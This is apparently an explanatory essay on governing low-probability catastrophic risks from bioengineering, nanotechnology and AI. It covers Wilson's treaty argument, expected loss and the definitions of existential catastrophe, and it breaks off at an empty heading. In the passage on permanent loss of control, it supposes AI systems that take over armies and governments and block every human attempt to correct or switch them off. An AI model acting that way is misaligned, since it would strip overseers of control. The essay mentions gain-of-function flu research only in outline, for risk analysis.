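# Low-Probability Catastrophic Risks from Bioengineering, Nanotechnology and Artificial Intelligence: The Case for Governing Them

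## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A low-probability catastrophic risk is a danger that will probably never happen but would kill a large part of humanity or end its future if it did. Some of these risks are natural, such as a large asteroid hitting Earth. Others come from technology, such as accidents and attacks involving engineered organisms, molecular-scale devices or artificial intelligence. Lawyers, economists and philosophers have argued about this group of risks since the early 2000s.

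The claim is that low-probability catastrophic risks from bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence need governance of their own. Governance means the laws, treaties, standards, institutions and oversight through which people manage a risk. It includes rules made outside government, such as a safety code that a laboratory adopts for itself. The argument is that these technologies could do irreparable damage, the chance of which is small or unknown, and that states should agree on rules before anything goes wrong, because markets, courts and the agencies that handle ordinary hazards will not manage these risks adequately. Grant Wilson, then with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made this case for all three technologies together in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013).

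Most regulation developed in response to harms that are frequent enough to measure or have happened at least once. A transport ministry, for example, can count last year's road deaths, lower a speed limit and count again. Governments can't do this with engineered pandemics because there are no past cases to count. In *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Beckstead and his co-authors observe that a risk tends to attract attention after an event of its type, and that nobody can learn to handle unprecedented risks by trial and error.

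Wiener (2016) calls this neglect the "tragedy of the uncommons." In the tragedy of the commons, fishermen empty a shared sea because each gains by taking more. But they can see the catch shrink, and societies have often learned from such experience to act together. Societies can't learn this way from rare catastrophes. In a public lecture on the same theme, Wiener named three causes of the neglect. First, people judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, and here no example exists. Second, their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Third, the threat of later penalties deters little when the disaster might leave nobody able to pay or collect them.

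Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe the opposite complaint, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that developed countries spend too much on preventing rare disasters because the public overestimates the ones it dreads and politicians follow the public. The two complaints can both be true if people dread only disasters they can picture, such as a nuclear meltdown, and not a pathogen that nobody has yet designed. Still, Sunstein's argument means that anyone who wants new rules has to justify them, because there is no end of conceivable disasters and money a government spends on preventing one can't be spent on illnesses people already have.

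### The three technologies

Bioengineering is the engineering of living things. In its older form, scientists cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Drug makers produce insulin this way, and by 2011 genetically engineered varieties covered 94 per cent of American soybean acreage. In the newer form, synthetic biology, researchers compose a DNA sequence on a computer, print it and put it into a cell whose own genes they have removed. By 2012, Wilson reports, a private person could order custom DNA online for a few thousand dollars. The same skills can make a virus more dangerous. In 2011 two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily among ferrets. Defenders said the work would help prepare a remedy in case the virus mutated naturally, while critics feared that the altered virus might escape or that someone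 might copy it to do harm. Such work is called dual-use research because its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre; a strand of DNA is 2 nanometres across and a human hair about 100,000. Familiar substances can behave differently at that scale. Gold, for instance, changes colour and melts at a different temperature. The simplest products, fine particles and coatings, were already in sunscreen, tennis rackets and stain-resistant trousers when Wilson wrote. Laboratories were testing structures that respond to their surroundings, including a device that carries a drug to inflamed brain cells in rabbits. A more ambitious goal is molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products atom by atom. In 2012 this existed only in computer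 models, but most of the worry about catastrophe concerns it, because it might produce new weapons that are hard to detect or machines that copy themselves without stopping.

Artificial intelligence (AI) means building machines to do things that people otherwise do by thinking. A narrow system works in one domain, such as chess, while a general one would plan and learn across every domain in which humans can. Wilson's examples were the IBM computers that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and former champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and a Google car that had driven itself 140,000 miles. Programs that converse and write software have since become everyday products. Wilson was concerned about a future machine that would be better than people at designing machines. It could design its own successor, which could then do the same, a process that the British mathematician I. J. Good described in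 1965 as an "intelligence explosion". People might then be unable to predict or control the result.

Bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence are all emerging technologies, meaning that they are still developing fast and nobody has yet observed their largest effects. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, shares these features. Wilson and Baum (2013) added it to the group in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, and so did the Oxford group a year later. Wilson also expected these technologies to merge, for example when an AI system designs new organisms or nanoscale devices.

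### Wilson's argument

Wilson rests his proposal on three premises, and the argument comes out as follows.

1. Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI pose global catastrophic risks (of serious damage to human well-being worldwide) and existential risks (of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects).
2. Existing international rules either do not reach these technologies or do too little about the risks.
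3. A treaty built on the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require protection before science has established a harm, could bring the risks down to an acceptable level.
4. Therefore states should conclude such a treaty, and soon.

The conclusion also requires the premise that states ought to reduce a risk of this kind when the sacrifice is bearable. Wilson plainly accepts this premise, since he writes that mankind should be careful with a gamble that could end in mass death. But although he describes the benefits of each technology at length, he does not estimate how long a treaty might delay medicines or materials, so readers have to make that estimate themselves.

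The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "posing" a risk. Wilson sets a very low bar, saying that AI qualifies "even if the chance of this risk materializing is enormously low". On that reading, an analyst can establish the premise by showing that a catastrophe is possible. This is easy to show, but it gives a government very little reason to act, because a great many things are possible. The argument becomes stronger only if it also gives some idea of how probable the catastrophe is, or a reason why its probability hardly matters.

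The evidence for a gap in the law is uneven. Wilson examines treaties on biodiversity, trade in modified organisms, biological weapons and human dignity, but only for bioengineering. He gives nanotechnology and AI one sentence, which describes them as essentially unregulated at the international level. He also argues, from failed lawsuits against a particle accelerator, that courts do not fill the gap. Few people have checked his result. According to *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, only a handful of studies have asked whether international law or the United Nations is fit for such risks. A more recent article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), accepts that regulatory initiatives for AI now exist, but objects that they cover consumer safety, cybersecurity, data protection and privacy, and not the threat to humanity's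 existence.

Wilson also ranked the technologies by how soon they could become dangerous. He considered bioengineering an immediate risk and nanotechnology and AI future ones, because laboratories already held the altered bird flu virus and had a record of accidents, whereas molecular manufacturing did not exist and AI was "nowhere near" a dangerous level. Within bioengineering, he counted accidental release and bioterrorism as present dangers and the inheritable redesign of human beings as a later one. The ranking does not measure which danger is the most probable over a century or which would do the most harm, and a low-ranked technology can move up quickly if the engineering advances quickly.

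### Credence and expected loss

An insurer can base the probability of a car crash on how often drivers crash. No such frequency exists for the end of civilisation, so its probability has to be a credence, the degree of belief that the available evidence supports. For example, a credence of 1 in 10,000 that an engineered virus will cause a pandemic this decade is a measure of how strongly the evidence supports that prediction. New evidence can change the credence even when the laboratories and the viruses have not changed. Two careful people may also interpret the same evidence differently, which seldom happens with a long run of crash statistics.

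Expected loss combines a credence with the size of the harm. The analyst multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

Suppose that one danger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 10 million people and otherwise does nothing. Its expected loss is 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 1,000 deaths. A second danger will kill 1,000 people for certain, so its expected loss is also 1,000 deaths. By this measure the two are equally bad, and a government should be willing to pay as much to remove one as the other. This is why policymakers consider improbable dangers at all. The Oxford group argues that when hundreds of millions or billions of lives are at stake, even a small probability gives an expected loss in the millions.

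The expected loss is only as accurate as the credence used to calculate it. If the true chance in the example is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths; if it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is 100. A tenfold error in either direction would be unsurprising for an event that has never happened. The expected loss of 1,000 deaths is also not a forecast, since the first danger will kill either 10 million people or nobody.

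### Why equal expected losses may need different treatment

Rheinberger and Treich discuss a thought experiment of Sunstein's about three environmental problems. One has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and a third is certain to kill 200. Each has an expected loss of 200 deaths, so standard cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money, gives all three the same priority. Sunstein would put the first problem ahead of the others because, he argues, losing about two-thirds of the American population is far worse than a million separate losses of 200 people.

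The cases differ in whether the deaths are correlated, meaning that they happen together or not at all. This is why the American President and Vice President do not fly together. If each flight has a probability *p* of crashing, the expected number of deaths is 2*p* whether or not they share a plane. The probability that both die is *p* if they share a plane and *p*² if they fly separately. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, separate flights cut the chance of losing both leaders to 1 in 10 billion, but nearly double the chance of losing at least one.

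Bunching is not always worse. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and who know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves, and Schelling thought they should board together because there would then be almost no chance of any of them being left to grieve for the others. Whether bunching is worse depends on how much the survivors need the people who die. A disaster that kills a large part of humanity is more like the presidential case, because its victims include doctors, farmers and officials on whom any recovery would depend.

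Most people surveyed do not think a given number of deaths is worse if they happen all at once. Of 222 people in a study of the London Underground, 20 per cent agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger and Treich find more evidence for this pattern than against it. It is doubtful how far this evidence applies to global catastrophe, because most of the studies put fewer than 1,000 lives at stake, all the choices were hypothetical, and the answers shifted with the wording. Sunstein asked about as many as 200 million deaths and the answers leaned the same way, but this may only show that people cannot feel the difference between enormous numbers.

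Irreversibility is another reason to treat the cases differently, and it matters most for the worst catastrophes. Every death is irreversible, but a world that lost 10 million people could still rebuild, and very probably would. Extinction would leave nobody to rebuild and prevent any future generations from being born. A permanent collapse of civilisation would come close to that.

Another idea is that a catastrophe may leave no chance to try again. Safety rules usually improve after failures, when investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. Wiener holds that the inability to learn this way is the best argument for precaution against rare catastrophes. That seems right for a catastrophe that nobody survives. It is less clearly right for bioengineering as a whole, where small failures are common enough to study and regulators can learn a good deal from them if someone reports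 them. Wilson cites an Associated Press review of more than 100 laboratory accidents and lost shipments in the United States between 2003 and 2007.

### Whether the probability is low

The phrase "low probability" is a premise that people dispute from both sides. Wilson calls the chances relatively low throughout, but he also quotes the astronomer Martin Rees as giving humanity a fifty per cent chance of extinction before the twenty-second century. He took that figure from a magazine review of Rees's book and does not reconcile it with the rest of his article. The Future of Humanity Institute brief reports that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century above 10 per cent, though people who attend such a conference are not a random sample. For AI, however, the disagreement extends well beyond such participants. *Confronting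 Catastrophic Risk* starts from the warning by many AI experts that the chance of an existential threat is "non-trivial".

The disagreement about probability affects which argument for action is needed. If the probability is 10 per cent, a government needs no special theory to justify acting, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. If it is one in a billion, the case depends entirely on whether a large enough loss can outweigh a minute probability, and many people think it cannot. If nobody knows the probability, it is wrong to call it "low", because not knowing how likely a catastrophe is gives no evidence of safety.

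To judge the claim, then, an analyst has to answer these questions, roughly in this order, since a later answer often depends on an earlier one:

1. Would the harm be one from which humanity could recover, or would it be permanent?
2. Is there a credible route from the technology to that harm, step by step, for engineered organisms, for nanotechnology and for AI?
3. What probability does the evidence support when there is no track record?
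4. How large is the loss, and can anyone put a value on it?
5. How much should a very small probability of a very large loss count in a decision?
6. Would markets, courts and the judgement of the scientists involved control the risk well enough without new rules?
7. If not, what should national, European and international rules require?

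## Deciding whether a harm is global catastrophic or existential

Whether a harm is global catastrophic or existential depends mainly on whether humanity could recover from it. Many of the harms people fear from bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI lie between a disaster the world would rebuild after and extinction, and writers on the subject draw the line in different places.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its usual meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) defined "global catastrophic risk" and attached rough numbers to it. Bostrom revised his definition of existential risk in 2013, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) quotes the revision to criticise it. Toby Ord shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020). The Forecasting Research Institute needed thresholds exact enough to score forecasts,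 so for its 2022 tournament it based them on numbers of deaths and survivors. In the same year, the United States Congress put both terms into law in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. *Global Existential Risks*, by the political scientist Roger Pielke, quotes the Act's definitions.

| Source | Global catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | A "global endurable" harm: great destruction, but humanity recovers or copes | The end of Earth-originating intelligent life, or a permanent and drastic cut in its potential |
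| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is too little; 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough | Extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or a permanent and drastic fall in its quality of life compared with what was possible |
| Bostrom, 2013, quoted by Cremer and Kemp | – | Premature extinction, or permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for "desirable future development" |
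| *The Precipice*, 2020 | – | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | More than 10 per cent of humans die within five years | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left |
| 2022 Act, quoted by Pielke | Events that would significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale | Human extinction |

The two numerical thresholds for a global catastrophe are far apart. Ten per cent of the current population of a little over 8 billion is more than 800 million deaths, about 80 times the 10 million that Bostrom and Cirkovic consider sufficient. Bostrom and Cirkovic do not classify events that cause between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, and say that the subject does not yet need an exact cut-off. Their test does not require harm in every region, and a large enough economic loss can meet it with few deaths. A review article, *Extinction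 of the human species* (2025), says that global catastrophic risk still has no single precise definition. Two people who give different probabilities for a "global catastrophe" may therefore be talking about different events.

Definitions of existential catastrophe differ on whether there can be survivors. Under the Act, only extinction counts. If civilisation collapsed and the survivors never rebuilt it, Bostrom and Ord would call that existential, but an American official applying the Act would have to classify it as global catastrophic. *Senate Report 117-254*, on an earlier version of the bill, described risks that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy" civilisation. The enacted definition omits "destroy", but presumably still covers the destruction of civilisation as a form of harm.

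### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's 2002 grid sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a death is personal and terminal. A national recession is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. He classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

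The 2008 version has twelve cells. It adds harms too slight to notice, such as the loss of one hair, and a "trans-generational" scope that covers everyone who could ever live. Global catastrophic risks occupy the four cells in which the scope is global or trans-generational and the intensity is endurable or terminal. Existential risks are the most severe of these, so every existential risk is also a global catastrophic one. When people contrast the two terms, they use "global catastrophic" for a harm in those four cells from which humanity could recover.

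Bostrom calls a disaster "terminal" for the people it kills or irreversibly cripples, so that they can no longer live anything like the life they want. His examples include life imprisonment and permanent enslavement. Wilson takes the word to mean "fatal", which is too narrow. That reading also does not fit his own definition of existential risk, which includes severe and permanent harm to the quality of human life.

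*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the grid demotes real suffering because Bostrom sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and relegates violence on a planetary scale to a lesser class. Bostrom invited this objection by calling the world wars and the great plagues "mere ripples" against the whole course of human life. But he also wrote that an endurable risk is not necessarily acceptable or minor, giving the example of a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years. The grid sorts harms by whether humanity could recover from them, not by how much attention they deserve. A government may have very good reasons to work on a likely war before an unlikely extinction.

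### Four classes of existential catastrophe

In 2013 Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. They all refer to "technological maturity", by which he means the highest level of economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. The classes are:

1. Human extinction, in which humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
2. Permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never reach maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or stops advancing.
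3. Flawed realisation, in which civilisation reaches maturity in a form that is bad and that nobody can put right.
4. Subsequent ruination, in which civilisation reaches maturity in good order and is ruined later, before it has achieved most of what it could.

An engineered virus mainly threatens extinction or stagnation, because it does harm by killing people. AI could lead to any of the four outcomes, including ones in which nobody dies. Even someone who doubts that technological maturity is a sensible goal therefore has a practical reason to look beyond extinction when judging AI.

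### Why probability is separate

Wilson defines an existential risk as a "low-probability, high impact risk" that could cause extinction or permanent harm. The definition should not include "low-probability". Bostrom and Cirkovic describe the severity of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability, but they categorize it by scope and intensity alone. Adding probability would require a third axis on the diagram.

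If new evidence raised the chance of a deadly engineered pandemic from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3, Wilson's definition, read literally, would no longer count the pandemic as an existential risk, even though it had become more urgent. The classification should not change, because the harm would be the same.

A risk must have some probability, but Bostrom requires only that people at the time could not rule the harm out. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because people at the time did not know enough to rule it out. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2022 likewise called for an assessment with separate estimates of how likely the risks were and what their consequences could be.

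Mixing up the categories can also distort a probability. Wilson attributes to Martin Rees a fifty per cent chance of extinction, but Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation on Earth would survive to the end of the century. Our civilisation could end while hundreds of millions of people lived on, and their descendants might build another. Rees's figure therefore covers a much wider range of outcomes than extinction, and his estimate for extinction alone could have been far lower.

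### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for treating extinction as a separate kind of harm comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody agrees that peace is the best of the three and the total war the worst. Parfit asks whether the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, or between that war and the one that kills everyone.

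In a world of 8 billion, a war that kills 99 per cent of people takes 7.92 billion lives, and killing the rest takes another 80 million. Measured by deaths, the step from peace to near-extinction is 99 times as large as the step from near-extinction to extinction. Parfit expected most people to agree that the first step is larger, but he thought they were badly wrong. He argued that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. If one person in a hundred survives, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead, whereas extinction would rule out that future.

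Parfit expected utilitarians to agree with his conclusion because they would regret the lost happiness of all the people never born. He also expected agreement from those who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which would end forever. Someone who gives no weight to future people or future achievements can reject his conclusion and judge the harm by the number of deaths. Public opinion does not settle the matter. Cremer and Kemp cite surveys by Schubert and colleagues in which ordinary people agreed with specialists in some contexts, but the answers depended heavily on how the researchers framed the questions.

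Even if we accept Parfit's comparison, it gives no reason to think extinction likely, and sacrificing people alive today for the sake of later ones would need a further argument. For classification, its most important assumption is that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. If they had only an even chance of recovering, the expected loss from that war would be about half the loss Parfit attributes to extinction, and the gap between the two wars would be much smaller than he supposed.

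### Whether civilisation would recover

The evidence on recovery is reasonably good for losses of around 10 per cent of the population, but it weakens quickly for larger losses. Losing a tenth of today's population would leave about 7.5 billion people, roughly as many as were alive in 2016. Bostrom and Cirkovic list more than a dozen disasters that each probably killed over 10 million people, including the An Shi and Taiping rebellions in China, the Black Death, the 1918 influenza and both world wars. Humanity went on to grow in numbers and knowledge after each of them. The Black Death may have killed a tenth of the people then living, although the estimates are rough.

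Losing half of humanity would leave a little over 4 billion people, the population of the mid-1970s. No global disaster on record has been that deadly, but some regional ones have. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of all Europeans in about five years. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, yet kingdoms, towns and universities kept working throughout. This is encouraging, but most fourteenth-century Europeans ate food grown nearby. Modern cities depend on electricity, fuel and fertiliser from far away, and half the workforce might not be enough to maintain the supply.

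Losing 99 per cent of the world's population would leave about 80 million people, fewer than lived in 500 BCE. The nearest historical parallel is the Americas after 1492, where by many estimates disease, war and forced labour killed as much as 90 per cent of the native population over a century and a half. The Aztec and Inca states fell, though their peoples survived. The parallel is imperfect because conquerors took the land in the Americas, whereas a global catastrophe might leave no outsiders to conquer or help the survivors.

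Informal notes by Arepo, Grilo and colleagues (2024) collect predictions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecasters gave a 69 per cent chance that, if the population fell below 400 million this century (a loss of about 95 per cent), it would exceed 1 billion again by the year 3000. If it fell below 100 million, they expected the return to 1 billion to take 1,381 years. That growth originally took about 2,300 years, so they evidently thought survivors would have a head start. These numbers deserve little weight because nobody will be able to check them within a forecaster's lifetime, and population is only a rough measure of civilisation.

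Survivors trying to rebuild civilization would inherit books, tools, refined metal and high-yielding crops, none of which the first farmers had. But people have already extracted much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, which might make a second industrial revolution harder. The chance of recovery also depends on the cause of the disaster, not just the death toll. A nuclear war destroys power stations that a virus would leave standing, and it may also ruin harvests. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* page points out that in many kinds of disaster, much of the damage comes afterwards, from the breakdown of social order.

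Nobody can know in advance whether humanity will recover from a collapse, so an analyst has to decide how to handle that uncertainty when classifying one. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes definitions that judge an event by what actually follows from those that judge it by what could be expected at the time. Under the first kind, a collapse is existential only if humanity never recovers, which people living through it could not yet know. Under the second, a collapse is existential if it destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future.

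A simple calculation illustrates the second approach. Let *r* be the chance that the survivors recover. Assume that a recovered world is as good as the old one would have been, and that a world that never recovers has no value. The second assumption exaggerates the loss. The event then destroys a share 1 − *r* of the expected value of the future. If *r* is 0.99, the share is 1 per cent, and hardly anyone would call the event existential. If *r* is 0.5, the share is half, and the event counts as existential even if the survivors do later recover. This definition depends on the chance of recovery after the disaster, but still not on the chance of the disaster itself.

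The same number lets an analyst avoid forcing a mixed case into one category:

chance of an existential catastrophe = chance of the disaster × (1 − *r*)

If a pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and humanity would fail to recover from it 1 time in 100, the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. The other 99 per cent of the risk is of a global catastrophe from which humanity recovers.

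### Four cases

The 1918 influenza is the easiest case to classify because it has already happened. It was global in scope, reaching almost every inhabited part of the world. It killed an estimated 17 million to 100 million people, out of a population of around 1.8 billion. That is well above Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of 10 million, and they class it as a global, endurable harm. It was not existential, since the world's population passed 2 billion within a decade. It also falls below the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a catastrophe, because even 100 million deaths would have been under 6 per cent of the population. The institute's forecasts of catastrophe therefore leave out a repeat of the deadliest influenza on record.

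Widespread nanoparticle toxicity is a slower harm. Manufacturers might put a new particle into paints, clothes and food packaging worldwide, then learn twenty years later that it damages the lungs. Wilson classes this as catastrophic but not existential, which seems right. The scope could be global and the deaths could pass 10 million, but exposure would vary from place to place, doctors would notice the illness while most people were still healthy, and factories could stop using the material. The harm would be existential only if the particle did something much stranger, such as making nearly everyone infertile before anyone found out. Bostrom left a gradual loss of human fertility off his list of likely causes of extinction because he thought it too improbable.

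Whether a harm counts as a global catastrophe depends heavily on the period over which deaths are counted. The World Health Organization attributes about 7 million early deaths a year to air pollution. That exceeds 10 million in two years, yet few people would call air pollution a global catastrophe in the sense of a single event. Bostrom and Cirkovic admit that their list of past catastrophes depends on how one separates and classifies "chronic conditions". An analyst comparing nanoparticles with a pandemic should therefore give both a number of deaths and a period. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's five-year limit, a toxic particle that killed a billion people evenly over fifty years would not qualify.

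If an engineered pandemic leaves survivors, its classification depends on recovery. Suppose the disease kills 30 per cent of humanity in two years. The harm is global, and about 2.5 billion deaths pass every threshold for a catastrophe. Nearly 6 billion people remain, with their machines and most of their skills. Historical evidence suggests that *r* is high, so the event is global catastrophic with a small existential share. If the disease kills 99 per cent, the existential share could be large, but nobody knows how large. If it leaves 4,000 people on scattered islands, the Forecasting Research Institute counts it as extinction. Under a strict reading of the Act, it would not be extinction as long as those islanders had children. One virus could produce any of these outcomes, depending on how it spread and how quickly governments closed borders, so the analyst has to classify the outcome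 rather than engineered pandemics as a whole.

The definitions differ most over a permanent loss of control to AI. Suppose AI systems come to run the world's armies, factories and governments, and people can never again correct them or switch them off. If the systems kill everyone, the classification is the same under every definition. If they let people live, in poverty and without any say, the outcome is not a catastrophe at all under the Forecasting Research Institute's thresholds unless many die, and it is not existential under the Act. Ord would class it as existential, because he divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation continues but is locked into a terrible form. In Bostrom's scheme it would be a flawed realisation.

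Whether losing control of AI systems is an existential harm depends mostly on whether the loss is permanent, which is also the hardest part to establish. A loss of control that engineers reverse after a year is at most a global catastrophe. Calling it existential requires a reason why people could never regain control, for example that the systems would anticipate and block every attempt. If the systems treat people kindly, people will still have lost self-government, and whether that loss is drastic depends on how much self-government is worth.

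### Whose idea of potential

That difficulty is close to the centre of Cremer and Kemp's criticism. They argue that a definition based on lost value or potential ties the study of extinction to one group's values. They call this group's outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs: that humans becoming something more than human has value, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that an act's effects on the far future can matter more than its effects today.

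Cremer and Kemp's best example is stagnation. If people lived fairly and sustainably for the next billion years without any major technical progress, that would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, in the same category as a nuclear war that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two outcomes as morally equivalent. They add that in one survey only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also worry that people who believe a vast future is at stake may recommend measures that harm those alive now. They propose separating the study of how extinction and catastrophe could happen from the ethical question of whether extinction, or any particular kind of society, would be bad.

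The survey figure is weak evidence about who is right, since, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, an unrepresentative view may still be true. It is better evidence that a public body should not adopt the view without asking the public. Their proposed separation also has limits, because choosing to study extinction over other events already reflects a belief that it matters. A definition confined to extinction would also leave out a world tyranny that could never end, which people of very different moral outlooks would want to prevent. Ord's wording is less open to the criticism than Bostrom's because it does not say what humanity's potential consists of, but the people who apply it would still have that disagreement.

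Defining existential harm as a list of outcomes would remove part of the disagreement. Extinction, unrecoverable collapse and inescapable oppression are recognisable without a theory of the best future. The list can then leave out a peaceful society that stops inventing things. Whether losing control to benevolent machines belongs on the list would remain disputed, and probably ought to, because that dispute is about values and no definition can settle it.

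### Slow and compound catastrophes

Most of the examples so far are single events with a date. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, 2018) argues that researchers have focused too much on such events. A disaster requires a hazard, such as a crop disease, but also vulnerability, such as a world that grows only one variety of wheat, and exposure, such as the number of people who depend on that wheat. Civilisation might become so vulnerable that it collapses after a hazard an earlier generation would have survived easily.

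The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar point about AI. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful system takes over, with an "accumulative" one, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions, such as mass manipulation, cyberattacks, pervasive surveillance and economic upheaval. Each is survivable, but they reinforce one another and weaken institutions until an ordinary crisis causes a collapse.

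Most of the definitions can accommodate slow harms. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a class of catastrophe, the "whimper", in which civilisation loses what it values "gradually but irrevocably". Bostrom and Cirkovic treat climate change as a danger that builds up over many decades or even centuries. They also observe that an earthquake does little harm to people who live in tents, so the damage depends on how people build as well as on geology. The Forecasting Research Institute's five-year limit excludes slow harms for a practical reason, which is that a forecast needs a point at which somebody can score it.

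The more serious problem is that analysts usually assess the dangers one at a time. Suppose that within five years a pandemic kills 4 per cent of humanity, a war that follows it kills 4 per cent, and a famine caused by both kills another 4 per cent. None of the three reaches the 10 per cent threshold, but together they kill 12 per cent. Someone who assessed each separately would report no global catastrophe and miss that the pandemic made the war and the famine more likely.

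Kasirzadeh's scenario is plausible, but nobody has measured how much disruption modern institutions can absorb before they fail, or shown that AI is bringing them close to that point. If any weakening of trust or stability counts as a step towards collapse, almost every social problem becomes an existential risk, and the category no longer helps anyone decide which problems to prioritise. Anyone who claims that a slow collapse is existential should meet the same standard as for a sudden one by identifying the final condition, explaining why people could not reverse it, and describing how each disruption makes the next one worse.

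## Tracing a route to catastrophe: engineered organisms and nanotechnology

An analyst who classifies an outcome as existential must still show that something could cause it. This requires a route, meaning a chain of steps from something people can do, or may soon be able to do, to harm on a global scale. The route is only as credible as its weakest step. For engineered organisms, the early steps have often happened but the later ones have not, while nobody has yet taken the first step toward the worst dangers of nanotechnology.

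### Why self-replication matters

Most industrial accidents do damage roughly in proportion to how much escapes. In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of toxic gas and killed thousands of people. A leak of one gram would have killed nobody, because gas thins out as it spreads. But a living organism makes copies of itself, so a release too small to see can be enough to start a disaster. The same would be true of a machine that could copy itself from whatever materials were nearby.

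A typical bacterium weighs about a picogram, which is a trillionth of a gram. Suppose that it divides every 20 minutes, that its descendants do the same, and that none of them die. After *n* doublings:

total mass = starting mass × 2ⁿ

Fifty doublings take less than 17 hours and turn a picogram of bacteria into about a kilogram. A hundred doublings take 33 hours. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, they produce about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, roughly the dry weight of everything alive on Earth.

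The amount released hardly matters in this calculation. Starting with a gram, a trillion times as much, would produce the same total only 40 doublings sooner, or about 13 hours. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of an escaping gas cuts the leak to a thousandth, but if it stops the same share of escaping bacteria, those that get through replace the lost number in ten doublings.

Replication can lead to catastrophe only if it continues from one host to the next or in the open environment. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim, but the disease almost never passes from one person to another, so the number of victims depends on how much an attacker spreads. *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (Baum and Wilson, 2013) notes that the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States.

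Bacteria have lived on Earth for more than three billion years without covering it, so something must limit their growth. One limit is food. Bacteria in a flask stop multiplying within a day or so because they run out of energy or an element they need, and most places outside a laboratory have much less food than a flask. Another limit is dispersal. Once a colony is dense, the cells in the middle have nothing left to eat and only those at the edge can grow, so the colony expands at a steady speed instead of doubling at regular intervals. Heat is a third limit, because the reactions that build a cell or a machine release heat, and a very fast replicator would overheat.

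Predators and immune systems also limit growth. A population that would otherwise double each period grows only if more than half of it survives. If 60 per cent survives, the population grows by 20 per cent each period and needs 380 periods, not 100, to reach the mass in the example. If 49 per cent survives, it dies out. By common estimates, viruses alone kill about a fifth of the bacteria in the sea every day. Anyone who claims that a new replicator could overrun the world therefore has to explain which of these limits would fail, and why.

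### Accidents with engineered pathogens

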